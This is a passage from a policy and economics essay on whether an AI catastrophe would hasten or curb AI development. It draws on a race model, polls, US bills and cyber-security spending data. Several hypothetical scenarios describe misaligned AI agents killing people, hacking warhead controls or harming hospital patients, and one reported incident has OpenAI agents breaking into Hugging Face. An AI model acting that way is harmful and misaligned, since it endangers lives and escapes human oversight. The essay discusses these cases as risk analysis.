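A player is indifferent between leading and following when L equals F. The term (1 − π)D cancels, which leaves V = I/((1 − 2S)π), or 12.5 in the example. Above that value, each player wants to go first, however terrible the catastrophe would be. But deploying is worthwhile only if L is above zero, which requires V to exceed (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π), or 37.5. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. When D rises to 1,000, the bottom of the region stays at 12.5 and the top moves from 37.5 to 262.5.

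Nuclear deterrence works differently because a country that holds back from a first strike can remain at peace. Its payoff from waiting is then about zero, so D does not cancel, and a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent. In Tan's AGI race, a side that waits can still be harmed by its rival's mistake.

A warning shot that only convinced both players that D was larger would therefore change nothing, but it would speed up the race if each player trusted its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose a player thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being aligned and its rival's only 75%. The value of following falls to −25, and the margin in favour of leading grows from 6 to 11. If a warning shot then doubles the player's estimate of D to 200, the margin grows to 16, so the more a player fears disaster, the more reason it has to hurry. Both players can reason this way at once, although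 they cannot both be right about who is safer. Tan sees the same reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI.

### Conditions under which the race slows

The table shows how the incentive changes with the assumptions. V is 20 and I is 10 in every row. Unless a row states otherwise, D is 100, π is 0.8 and the follower gets none of the prize.

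| Case | Leading | Following | Margin for leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | −14 | −20 | 6 |
| Catastrophe ten times worse | −194 | −200 | 6 |
| Player thinks its rival's AGI is less safe (π = 0.75) | −14 | −25 | 11 |
| Same belief, catastrophe twice as bad | −34 | −50 | 16 |
| Leader alone owes a further 50 if its AGI is misaligned | −24 | −20 | −4 |
| Follower gets a quarter of the prize | −18 | −16 | −2 |
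| Both players think alignment less likely (π = 0.4) | −62 | −60 | −2 |

D cancels only if the catastrophe harms both players equally. That is plausible for human extinction but much less so for the smaller disasters that could serve as warning shots. If a company's AI shut down a power grid, the company might face lawsuits and lose customers while its rivals did not. In the example, following becomes the better choice if the leader faces an extra liability of more than 30.

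Tan proposes to create such a liability deliberately. Developers would deposit money before deploying an AGI and forfeit it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate. They would have to pay in advance because nobody could collect damages after an extinction. The liability would have to be 2D to make the leader as cautious as a planner who counted both players' losses. Tan concedes that no company or country could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, but smaller sums would still narrow the suicide region.

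The result also depends on the winner taking almost the entire prize. If the players agreed beforehand to share the gains, they would have less to fear from coming second. In the example, a 40% share for the follower would eliminate the suicide region. It is uncertain whether AGI would be winner-takes-all. If several companies or countries reached it within months of one another and each earned a good return, the pressure to deploy first would be much weaker.

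Tan's argument about warning shots concentrates on D, but a warning shot could also change π. If a rogue AI did serious damage, both players might conclude that their own systems were less likely to be aligned than they had thought. If π fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the value of V above which players want to lead would double from 12.5 to 25, so with V at 20 neither would want to lead. This effect is weak if the prize is huge compared with the cost of building the AI. With V at 1,000, π would have to fall below 1% before the players lost interest. A disaster caused by misuse would give them less reason to revise π, so it would be less likely to slow them down.

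The most important assumption is that the rival will deploy. If both players in the starting case hold back, each gets zero, which is better than −14 or −20. A player would therefore hold back if it were sure its rival would too. But if the catastrophe were smaller, with D below 30, a player would gain by deploying even if its rival held back. A worse catastrophe thus makes mutual restraint easier to sustain, if each side can trust the other.

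Tan acknowledges that a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon found stable cooperation when the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that RAND's players choose before the race begins, whereas the players in Tan's model are already racing. But governments can still negotiate during a race. Tan agrees that reliable monitoring could calm the players while neither was close to deploying, though it might set off a sprint once one was close.

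The model therefore shows only that sensible governments could respond to a warning by racing harder. Tan notes that the American and Chinese efforts accelerated in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of catastrophe. The acceleration is consistent with the model, but it would also have happened if the people in charge had not believed the warnings.

### Selling the danger and the remedy

When Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was too dangerous for general release, Sam Altman, the chief executive of its rival OpenAI, accused it of marketing through fear. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that he made the accusation on the Core Memory podcast, where he compared the company's message to telling people you have built a bomb and are about to drop it on them, and then offering to sell them a shelter.

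The comparison is partly right. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, the model's dangerous abilities came from general improvements, not special training in hacking. A developer that improves its models for ordinary customers can therefore create a new threat, and it then has the best tool for defending against that threat. The demand Beck calls a "bottomless barrel" can continue this way without a conspiracy.

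Anthropic can answer that it held back a product it could have sold widely, to give defenders a head start. Platformer reports that Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security, which fits badly with the picture of a company selling shelters. The free use it gave its Glasswing partners is weaker evidence, since Microsoft's free trials after SolarWinds turned into paid contracts. Altman has his own interests here, because OpenAI competes with Anthropic for the same customers.

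Critics have extended the charge from Mythos to warnings about human extinction. Brian Merchant (2026), in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out*, argues that this narrative leaves Anthropic and OpenAI "poised for maximal profit". The communication scholar Michael Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, is more careful. He accepts that the risks can be real, but argues that the warnings are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not". Investors who have put enormous sums into AI need to believe that it is very powerful, and warnings that it could end civilisation suggest that it can also handle office tasks such as email.

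Scott Alexander, one of the people behind *AI 2027*, rejects the idea that AI companies invented the danger. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), he cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Alexander also shows that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Some employees have given up fortunes to warn people about it. One of them, Jacob Coxon, left Anthropic in September 2026 and insisted that the warnings were not a marketing stunt.

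This is strong evidence that many of the warnings are sincere, but it doesn't refute Serazio's version of the charge, because a sincere warning can still help to sell a product. However, Serazio lacks evidence that the warnings do so. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI, and the themes he reports include empowerment and efficiency, which suggests that advertisers usually expect usefulness to sell better than danger. *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026) describes one exception, a commercial about asking "hard questions" that alludes to the technology's dangers.

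After an AI catastrophe, governments would need advice from people who understood the most capable models, and many of those people work for the companies that sell them. This conflict of interest would matter even if everyone were sincere, because an executive could believe that the next model was the best protection and still be a poor judge of whether air filters, software repairs or a halt to development would work better.

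## The case that a catastrophe would turn people against AI

The executives a government consulted after an AI catastrophe might also be the people the public blamed for it. On a third view, that blame would determine how the government responded. If people could see who had died and which company was at fault, voters would demand action and officials would take it. Officials would know whom to regulate, because only a few companies build frontier models and their data centres are too large to hide. Most voters would also lose little from regulation, since they gain much less from the next frontier model than its makers do.

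### A disaster with someone to blame

Soares used COVID-19 to test how governments respond to a warning shot. The pseudonymous writer lc rejects the comparison in *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* (2022). lc regards the pandemic as a natural event that left people with only "boring institutional failures" to be angry about, whereas an accident at an AI company would give them a culprit. lc instead compares such an accident to the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island, which has not been conclusively linked to any deaths but led to rules that, in lc's view, made new American plants not worth building. If the media could blame an AI laboratory for millions of deaths, lc would expect "a near shutdown of AI research".

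In reply to readers, lc described how a catastrophe might turn people against AI. A large technology company sells an AI agent that is competent at war games but not at AI research. Customers install it in infrastructure and military equipment, and a group of these agents turns on people and kills many of them. Everyone knows who sold the product, so politicians compete to condemn the company. It closes its AI research, and Congress sets up a regulator like the one that approves medicines. lc thinks such an accident is unlikely, because a misaligned AI able to do that much damage could probably kill everyone.

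Several readers of *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* doubted that it would be clear an AI was to blame. Donald Hobson imagined a nuclear warhead exploding in a city. In his scenario, some experts blame an AI that hacked the controls, while others blame human hackers, terrorists or an accident. A year later the evidence points to an AI, but nobody knows which one, and the news has stopped covering the story.

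Holly Elmore, the founder of PauseAI US, which campaigns to pause frontier AI, would welcome a backlash. But in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, Elmore (2025) expects a disaster to cause confusion by default. In Elmore's example, a misaligned AI kills several thousand intensive-care patients. One hospital reports a power cut and another a bad software update. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has moved on. Elmore argues that a disaster works as a warning only for people who already know what it would mean and what to do next.

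A reader called Bucky agreed with lc that a large AI disaster would bring strong regulation, but thought that small ones would not. Bucky also thought small disasters were more likely, because weaker systems would cause them. Rob Bensinger objected to lc's confident title and found it entirely plausible that a disaster would speed up AI development overall.

These objections narrow lc's prediction without refuting it. The prediction is most convincing for a sudden accident involving a well-known company's product, and less so for a pandemic of uncertain origin or for misuse, where the public can blame the criminal.

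### Whether governments could act on the anger

Public anger reduces the supply of AI only if governments can enforce limits. One of lc's readers wrote that regulation would be "surprisingly effective" if building a dangerous AI took specialised hardware that only very large companies could afford. If anyone could build one on an old laptop, the reader wrote, a ban would work about as well as bans on strong encryption, which teenagers evade by using messaging apps.

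For now, the second possibility is closer to the truth. Barnett and Scher note that training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, though they warn that this could change. They want governments to build an "Off Switch" before a crisis, the technical and legal ability to monitor AI development and halt it on demand. The American government has already shown that it can restrict a leading developer. In June 2026 it made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks.

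Enforcement would still be incomplete. Another reader pointed out that a ban on large groups of chips would stop much computing unrelated to AI, and that a narrower ban would let developers disguise their work. Companies could also move abroad. lc answered that such obstacles would still slow research. Jackson Wagner worried that a partial ban would remove the most advanced projects and leave later ones to start in secret or abroad, which would delay advanced AI but make it less likely to be aligned.

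### Who would miss the next frontier model

Voters should find it easier to give up a technology that mostly enriches other people. In a poll reported by Fortune (2026), 68% of business leaders expected to be better off in five years, but only 27% of workers did. In a survey described by Gizmodo, Americans had to choose between helping workers who lose their jobs to AI and encouraging technology companies to out-compete the rest of the world. Nearly 60% chose helping workers, as did half of Donald Trump's voters.

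However, disliking AI does not keep people from using it. In a survey of 2,000 people in Britain in April 2026, almost half said they would rather avoid AI-based technologies, yet 43% expected to use AI in future and only 26% did not (King's College London, 2026). In the United States, use of AI rose as opinion of it worsened. In a Quinnipiac poll in March 2026, 55% of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from a year earlier (Bloomberg Government, *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them*, 2026). Over the same period, the share who never used AI fell from 33% to 27%, and the share who used it to research topics rose from 37% to 51% (Quinnipiac University, 2026).

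People can use AI and still support limits on it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found in June and July that 63% of heavy AI users and 71% of non-users thought there was too little regulation. This supports the backlash view, because the government could halt frontier development by forbidding more capable models while consumers kept using today's chatbots.

### Concern without a disaster

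In the 2026 essay *Warning Shots: A Theory*, David Scott Krueger argues that people may turn against AI development before any catastrophe. He has watched concern grow for more than 15 years, and very quickly since the start of 2026. He thinks most people care about the danger once they understand it, so a lesser incident or a public statement by experts could be enough. Job losses could also create the will to stop AI.

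Krueger's new argument is that politicians could wait for most past disasters to happen before acting because their own lives were not at stake, but a single AI incident could kill everyone, including them. He expects politicians who grasp this to treat AI like a possible war with a rival power. He considers nuclear weapons the best comparison, since governments understood how destructive the weapons were before seeing one explode.

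That comparison can also support the opposite prediction, because countries that understand a danger may still fear that a rival will get ahead. Governments that foresaw the power of the atomic bomb hurried to build one, and the United States and the Soviet Union kept building them after the war. Krueger notes that both countries at least claimed to want complete nuclear disarmament but could not agree on the details.

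The polls support part of Krueger's account. Between February–March and June–July 2026, the share of Americans who told Annenberg that there was too little AI regulation rose from 65% to 68%, with a five-point rise among Republicans. But in University of Maryland surveys, support for requiring AI programs to pass a government test before use was 81% in 2024 and 79% later. That support was already so high that it had little room to grow.

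An incident short of a catastrophe can apparently persuade people who ignore experts. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in which participants rated messages about AI as they heard them. In July the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August it told the story of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, and catastrophic risks no longer seemed implausible to either group. Focus groups are small, and the August script differed in other ways, so the incident may not account for the whole change. Most participants had never heard of the incident and took it as a warning only after someone explained it to them, as Elmore would expect.

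### What people say they would support

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely American voters. The poll offered pairs of policies and included the main objection to each. The "standards" option would require companies to prevent extreme risks, such as AI that creates bioweapons or evades human control.

| Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|
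| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban on systems more powerful than today's | 66% to 21% |
| A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% |
| A local data centre with safeguards or no data centre | 47% to 38% |

Most voters in this poll therefore wanted regulated AI, but preferred a ban to no regulation. Support for banning a local data centre was 57% when the alternative was a data centre without AI-specific rules, and 38% when the alternative was one with safeguards.

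Majorities support a halt when the question is worded differently. In September 2026 Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill to pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported it, including 63% of Republicans, and 25% opposed it. A company that wanted to keep building after a disaster could propose safeguards instead of the ban, and responses to the data-centre question suggest that this would persuade many people.

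These polls asked about AI in ordinary times, and opinion might change after a disaster. *In the metaverse, politicians can hear you scream* (2026) offers some experimental evidence. It surveyed people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States and later had them read news coverage of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. In all four countries, the coverage increased support for regulating technology and made the issue seem more important. Anger accounted for part of the change, which fits lc's claim that a culprit matters. But nobody died in the scandal, and people who want a company regulated may go on using its products.

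### How far opinion predicts action

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 to test whether people act on their views about AI. Among those who had read no political message, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. Across the whole sample, almost 43% said they would sign a petition on Change.org, but about 3% did so when they got the link.

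The gap is a reason to discount stated support heavily. But the petitions were about jobs and the economy, and a disaster would provoke stronger feelings. Even 3% is equivalent to 6.8 million Americans, by the researchers' calculation. Of those who signed, 52% chose a petition asking for policies both to promote AI and to protect workers from it, and 36% chose one asking only for protection.

Reading a pessimistic political statement about AI raised the share of participants who wanted intervention by 6.7 percentage points. Optimistic and balanced statements lowered willingness to sign any petition by about 3 points. After a disaster, reassurance from companies and officials might therefore discourage people from acting even if it did not persuade them that AI was safe.

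A related difficulty is that few voters treat AI as a top issue. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June, in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but only 6% named it as one of their two most important issues. Jain expects AI to matter more to voters if the harm becomes real, and compares it to abortion. Polls taken before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022 did not show how badly the decision would hurt Republicans. But voters knew exactly what that decision had changed and who was responsible, and they might not know this after an AI catastrophe.

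### Lawsuits, a bankruptcy and an election

In October 2026 the AI companion service Character.AI, once valued at over $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy. Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (October 2026) notes that the company had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. Lawsuits can put pressure on an AI company, but their part in this bankruptcy is uncertain, and the bankruptcy did not shut down the service. In December a buyer bid over $32 million for the platform, subject to court approval. The company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (December 2026), says that the service will keep running and that the accounts of users under 18 will not pass to the buyer.

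Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, following Florida's suit in June. The eight allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it had encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026). OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. The suits show that officials will pursue a leading developer over harm to individuals, but they are not evidence that its customers are leaving, and a company can pay a large settlement and continue to grow.

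AI also became an issue in the November 2026 midterm elections. Senator Bernie Sanders called it a "major campaign issue all over the country" (quoted in Newsweek, *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*, 2026). Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026). These are everyday harms, and they may not have changed many votes. When the Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters in July which one issue they most wanted candidates to discuss, fewer than 4% named AI. According to the newsletter Transformer's post-election analysis, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, although campaign groups that favoured AI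 safety did well and the industry's did poorly.

### The bills in Congress

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major bills on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three.

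None of the three would override stronger state laws. As recently as July, the sponsors of the original FRONTIER Act wanted uniform national standards in place of differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). So politicians have become less willing to let AI companies build as they like, even without a catastrophe.

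But none of the bills is law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature. Even a strict law might increase purchases of AI, since a hospital that distrusts AI today might buy a model that a regulator had approved.

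### Restrictions for consumers, growth for the military

Anger could also reduce some kinds of demand while fear increased others. One of lc's readers argued that the real pressure had been against military uses of nuclear power, which largely escaped regulation anyway. The reader suggested that an AI disaster might similarly lead governments to ban the public from buying powerful chips while AI laboratories carried on. lc expected an AI catastrophe to bring a response like the one to the September 11 attacks, which included a new Department of Homeland Security and much larger budgets for the intelligence agencies. After an AI attack, those agencies would probably spend part of their larger budgets on AI.

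Voters might accept this division. Some conservative men in the Engagious groups worried that nothing would bind China if the United States regulated itself. Most of them supported a binding international agreement, but without one, the same worry would be a reason to let the military continue.

A fall in total spending could then be misleading. Suppose consumers and businesses buy 90 units of AI and security agencies buy 10. After a disaster, consumers and businesses cut their purchases to 60 and the agencies raise theirs to 30, so the total falls from 100 to 90. But if the agencies insist on the most capable models and ordinary customers do not, developers have more reason to build the next frontier model. Frontier development, which most worries Yudkowsky and Soares, would speed up even as the public saw fewer chatbots in schools and heard that the government had acted.

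### Where the three views part

Some of the disagreement is about history. lc expects people to reject AI because they rejected nuclear power, while those who expect more AI can point to the agencies that bought more from Microsoft after SolarWinds. Evidence can partly settle what past crises did to demand and which of them an AI catastrophe would most resemble.

Whether more AI would be a mistake depends on the technical question of whether defence against AI requires more capable AI. If it does, a public that forced a halt could leave itself exposed to anyone who kept developing it. If air filters, software repairs and existing models were enough, a halt would reduce safety much less.

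The people in charge might still choose something other than what the evidence supported or the voters wanted. They would have to act within days, while the cause was in dispute, rivals were still building AI, and AI companies were among their advisers.

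## Security spending after cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are a good first historical case because they are common, many victims are publicly traded companies, and researchers survey corporate security budgets every year. But the link from attack to demand is hard to interpret, because hackers attack networked software and victims usually respond by buying more of it.

Suppose hackers steal a shop's customer records through a flaw in its payment system. The shop could use less of the technology that failed, by keeping fewer records or taking some machines offline. More often it buys a program that monitors the network for intruders. That program needs wide access to the same machines and may have flaws of its own. The SolarWinds software that Russian hackers tampered with, for example, was a tool for monitoring networks. Whether the shop has bought more of the implicated technology depends on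 how broadly one defines it, because the shop has bought more networked software but may also have stopped using the payment system.

### Who gets the blame

Malicious attacks caused 55% of the data breaches in IBM's latest annual study, human error 23% and IT failures 22% (Underhill 2026, *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*). But a single breach can have several culprits. After the SolarWinds breach, people could blame Russian spies, two software makers or the agencies that had put off paying for better protection.

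Customers may also blame the company that was attacked. In 2013 criminals stole the payment card details of millions of customers of Target, an American retailer. *Information security breaches and IT security investments* (Jeong, Lee and Lim, 2019) reports that Target's sales fell by 5.3% and its profits by 46% in the quarter of the breach, and that it paid $10 million to settle a lawsuit.

A company's reason for spending depends on whom it blames. If it blames the attacker, it wants protection and may not care who sells it. If it blames the software maker, it may want a repaired version or a new supplier. If it blames itself for spending too little, it will probably spend more, though it may not need anything advanced. Underhill notes that more than half of the breached organisations in IBM's study had left sensitive data unencrypted.

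### What investors expect after a breach

In *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value*, Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2004) used share prices to estimate how much a breach costs the victim and how much it benefits companies that sell protection. Their method, the event study, compares how a share moved around an announcement with how it would probably have moved without it. If a share that normally moves in step with the market loses 1.1% over two days while the market gains 1%, its "abnormal return" is −2.1 percentage points, which researchers attribute to the announcement.

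The breached companies in the sample lost an average of 2.1% of their market value within two days of the announcement. The average loss was $1.65 billion per breach, which suggests that the sample included some very large companies. Losses varied with the type and size of the company and the year of the breach.

Over the same two days, the shares of companies that develop security technology gained an average of 1.36% more than expected, or $1.06 billion. Investors apparently expected a breach at one company to bring business to the security industry. The price change is direct evidence of that expectation but not of actual purchases, because most customers would not sign contracts until long after those two days.

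The study also dates from a time when breaches were less familiar. *Longitudinal analysis of information security incident spillover effects* (Pelletier, 2018) describes later research which found that victims' share prices had come to fall less and recover sooner. Some economists concluded that investors no longer punish careless companies enough to make them invest in security, and that governments should regulate those companies.

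Pelletier disagrees, based on 203 breaches at American companies between 2006 and 2016. For each breach, Pelletier compared how strongly share prices across the victim's sector moved with the market before and after the announcement. Investors treat a sector that moves more with the market as riskier, so every company in it pays more to raise money. The increase in risk after a breach was larger in later years than in 2006, by 1.21% in 2014 and 1.08% in 2016. Pelletier argues that companies therefore have a growing reason to improve security across their sector.

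That result is weaker evidence than the losses of individual victims. Pelletier dropped the 63 breaches that showed no statistically clear change, which could exaggerate the average effect. Many other events can also change a sector's risk during the months each comparison covers.

Jeong and colleagues studied how competitors' share prices responded to 118 breaches and 98 announcements of security investments from 2010 to 2017. When one company suffered a breach, its competitors' shares tended to gain, presumably because investors expected customers to switch to them. The gain was larger when the breach followed an investment in security. Many of these competitors depended on the same sort of software as the breached company.

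Competitors' shares also rose when a company announced an investment in security. Jeong and colleagues think investors saw the investment as making the whole network safer. If it does, security spending differs from buying a heavy car, which protects its occupants but endangers people in other cars.

### Whether companies then spend more

Some companies clearly spend more on security after a cyberattack. Target paid $162 million to update its security and recover from its 2013 breach, according to Jeong and colleagues. They also cite estimates by the research firm Gartner that worldwide security spending grew by 7.9% in 2014 and 8.2% in 2015, to $76.9 billion. They connect this growth with the breaches at Target and other large companies, but two years of similar growth do not show how much companies would have spent without the breaches.

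Surveys of security chiefs provide more direct evidence. IANS (2022) found that a breach or other incident at the company itself led to the largest budget increases, averaging 36%. High-profile events elsewhere in the industry raised budgets by 20%. A year later, IANS's *Gain Key 2023 Budget Insights* (2023) found that events elsewhere, such as highly publicised breaches, led to the largest increases, averaging 27%. Most of the security chiefs who gave this reason worked in healthcare, which had just suffered several large attacks. Routine annual increases averaged 7%.

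These averages include only companies whose budgets rose, so they leave out any company that suffered a breach but did not spend more. ASIS International's *Cybersecurity Budget Growth Slows but Doesn’t Stall* reports that in the 2023 survey, 80% of the security chiefs with larger budgets gave a main reason other than the usual annual change. Some of their companies spent more because they were moving their business online, so the 80% is not the share of increases caused by incidents.

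IBM avoids part of this problem by surveying only organisations that have suffered a breach. In IBM (2023), 51% planned to invest more in security after the breach, while 57% said they would pass its cost on to their customers. In IBM (2026), 64% planned to spend more on security. The share both rose and fell between those years, so the two figures do not show a trend. They suggest that a breach often raises planned spending, but that at least a third of victims plan no increase.

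### How long the increase lasts

A single breach may raise a budget once without making it grow year after year. Pelletier discusses a model by the economists Gordon and Loeb that helps to explain why. It sets an upper limit on what a company should spend on additional security:

Limit ≈ 0.37 × v × L

Here v is the probability of a successful attack if the company spends nothing more, and L is the company's loss from that attack. If v is 10% and L is $50 million, the expected loss is $5 million and the company should spend at most about $1.84 million. If a breach at a competitor convinces managers that v is 15%, the limit rises to $2.76 million and stays there until something else changes their estimate.

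A later version of the model adds the harm that a breach does to outsiders, such as customers whose data the hackers steal. If that harm is half as large as the company's own loss, the most that is worth spending from society's point of view is 1.5 times as high, or about $4.14 million. A company that counts only its own losses may therefore spend too little, even after a breach has alarmed its managers.

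Healthcare provides a rough check on how long the effect lasts. Two years after some healthcare companies reported such large increases, IANS and Artico Search's *2025 Security Budget Summary Report* (2025) listed healthcare among the industries with the slowest growth in security budgets. The surge had passed, but budgets were still growing, so the companies may still have been spending more than before the attacks.

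### When the protection itself fails

A faulty file in a software update, not an attacker, caused the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024. The update was for the company's Falcon software, which runs deep inside the Windows operating system to look for intruders. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. These were fewer than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers that airlines, banks and hospitals relied on.

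Investors reacted far more strongly to the outage than to the average breach in the study by Cavusoglu and colleagues. CrowdStrike's shares fell by 11% the same day and by more than a third within about two weeks, but they had recovered by late November.

CrowdStrike's high customer retention and 29% revenue growth just after the outage understate the risk to its business, because customers with long contracts could not easily leave within a few months. Revenue growth slowed to 20% in the quarter that ended in April 2025, but it had begun to slow before the outage, so it is unclear how much of the slowdown came from lost trust.

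Customers had practical reasons to stay with CrowdStrike, apart from its discounts. A company that removed Falcon would have been exposed to hackers until it had installed and tested a replacement, which would probably have needed similar access to its machines. CrowdStrike had also found the faulty file within hours and promised to test updates more thoroughly and release them in stages, so customers could reasonably believe that it would not repeat the mistake. If an AI model failed, its maker might not be able to trace the failure to a specific fault.

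The outage also shows that loyalty to a supplier differs from demand for a type of product. Few CrowdStrike customers could do without security software, but they could buy it from another company. If half of them had left, most would have switched to a competitor, and total purchases of security software might hardly have changed.

### Budgets in 2026

AI has made attacks cheaper. IBM found that one in four malicious breaches involved AI, a 56% increase over the previous year. Yet security budgets grew slowly. The table combines five years of figures from IANS and Artico Search with their 2026 survey of more than 500 security chiefs, as reported in *AI tops cybersecurity spending as CISOs boost budgets* (Lagonsin, 2026).

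| Year | Average growth in security budget | Share of companies whose budget rose |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 16% | 65% |
| 2022 | 17% | 78% |
| 2023 | 6% | 63% |
| 2024 | 8% | 62% |
| 2025 | 4% | 47% |
| 2026 | 5% | 45% |

The 2026 average reflects increases at a minority of companies, since budgets stayed flat at 45% and fell at 10%. Where budgets rose, 48% of security chiefs gave increased business or operational risk as the main reason, and only 3% named a major breach elsewhere in the industry. The 3% probably understates the influence of attacks, since a security chief worried about AI-enabled hacking could have chosen "risk" instead.

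Companies' finances mattered more than fear of attacks in determining whether they could increase security spending. *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that IANS found ownership type and financial performance were the most important factors in budget growth. Budgets rose at 71% of venture-backed companies and 52% of publicly listed ones.

Within those budgets, however, spending shifted toward software. AI was the top priority for new spending, and software of all kinds rose from 29% of the average budget to 35%. On those figures, a $100 budget with $29 for software would have become a $105 budget with nearly $37 for software. Software spending would have grown by about 27%, while spending on everything else, including staff, would have fallen by about 4%. This calculation is rough because the survey does not follow the same companies from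 year to year.

Lagonsin reports that AI security tools, counted as a separate category, still made up only 3% of the average budget. Some of the other software may count as AI mainly because of how companies market it. IANS researchers told Jones that vendors were racing to profit from the excitement about AI by adding AI features to their products.

Holmes reports in *AI Threats Are Reshaping Where Companies Spend Their Cybersecurity Budgets*, an article for The Information, that large companies have significantly raised their planned spending on AI models that detect vulnerabilities and on systems that monitor how employees use AI. Demand for the models is plainly defensive. Companies buy the monitoring systems because they have adopted AI themselves, so they would need them even if hackers had never used AI.

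### Plans and actual budgets

Budget increases look much more common in surveys that ask about the future. Business Standard's *Indian enterprises expect cybersecurity budgets to rise in FY27* (2026) reports that about 96% of Indian security and finance executives expect larger budgets as AI-powered attacks become more sophisticated. The consultancy BCG found that over 80% of about 300 security leaders were continuing to increase their budgets into 2027. In the IANS survey, 64% expected an increase in 2027, although only 45% had received one in 2026.

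ISG's *2026 Cybersecurity Study* (2026) surveyed actual budgets and also found average growth of 5%. This supports the IANS result, even though security leaders may be optimistic about their own budgets and the companies that run such surveys often sell security advice. The slow growth does not mean that companies feel safe, since 58% of ISG's respondents said their budgets were too small to deal with AI-related risks.

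One result suggests that news of a dangerous capability can affect security spending plans as much as an attack does. In May 2026, researchers went back to 456 of the 602 breached organisations in IBM's study and found that 78% had heard of highly advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos. IBM reports that 85% of organisations planned to spend more on security after learning what such models could do, while 64% had planned to after a breach.

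This fits the idea that a warning can raise demand before any disaster. But every organisation in the follow-up had already suffered a breach, so the 85% may reflect both the warning and the breach. The figure also measures intentions, and IBM sells security products.

### What flat totals mean

In the feedback model, slow budget growth amid more frequent attacks suggests that each additional attack leads to little additional buying.

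A flat budget can still be larger than it would have been without the attacks. IANS and Artico Search blame the slowdown in 2025 on uncertainty about tariffs, inflation and interest rates, which made companies cautious about all their spending. Fear of hackers may have protected security budgets from deeper cuts. Compounding the average growth rates in the table also gives a 2026 budget about 70% larger than in 2020, without adjusting for inflation. However, IANS and Artico Search attribute much of the early growth to the recovery from the pandemic, so attacks don't explain all of the increase.

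A security chief with no extra money can still buy more AI by spending less on other software or leaving jobs unfilled. The 2026 survey suggests something like this is happening, though 69% of security chiefs did not expect AI to reduce their existing staff.

Lagonsin also notes that some organisations pay for security AI from their IT, data or innovation budgets. Companies buy most of their technology for reasons other than defence. In 2025 security fell from 11.9% to 10.9% of IT spending, the first drop in five years, which IANS and Artico Search think was probably because companies were spending more on AI and cloud computing. As alarm about AI-enabled attacks grew, these companies increased their general technology spending faster than their security spending. Much of the growth in their demand for AI would probably have happened without any attacks.

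## Digital technology and virology after COVID-19

Alarm about hackers raised security budgets slowly. Demand for digital technology in general rose much faster in the spring of 2020, when lockdowns closed shops and sent office staff home. This is a familiar example of a crisis speeding up the use of a technology, but digital technology did not cause the pandemic. Laboratory virology, which some hold responsible for the pandemic, is a better test of whether a crisis raises demand for the technology implicated in it.

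### Remote work

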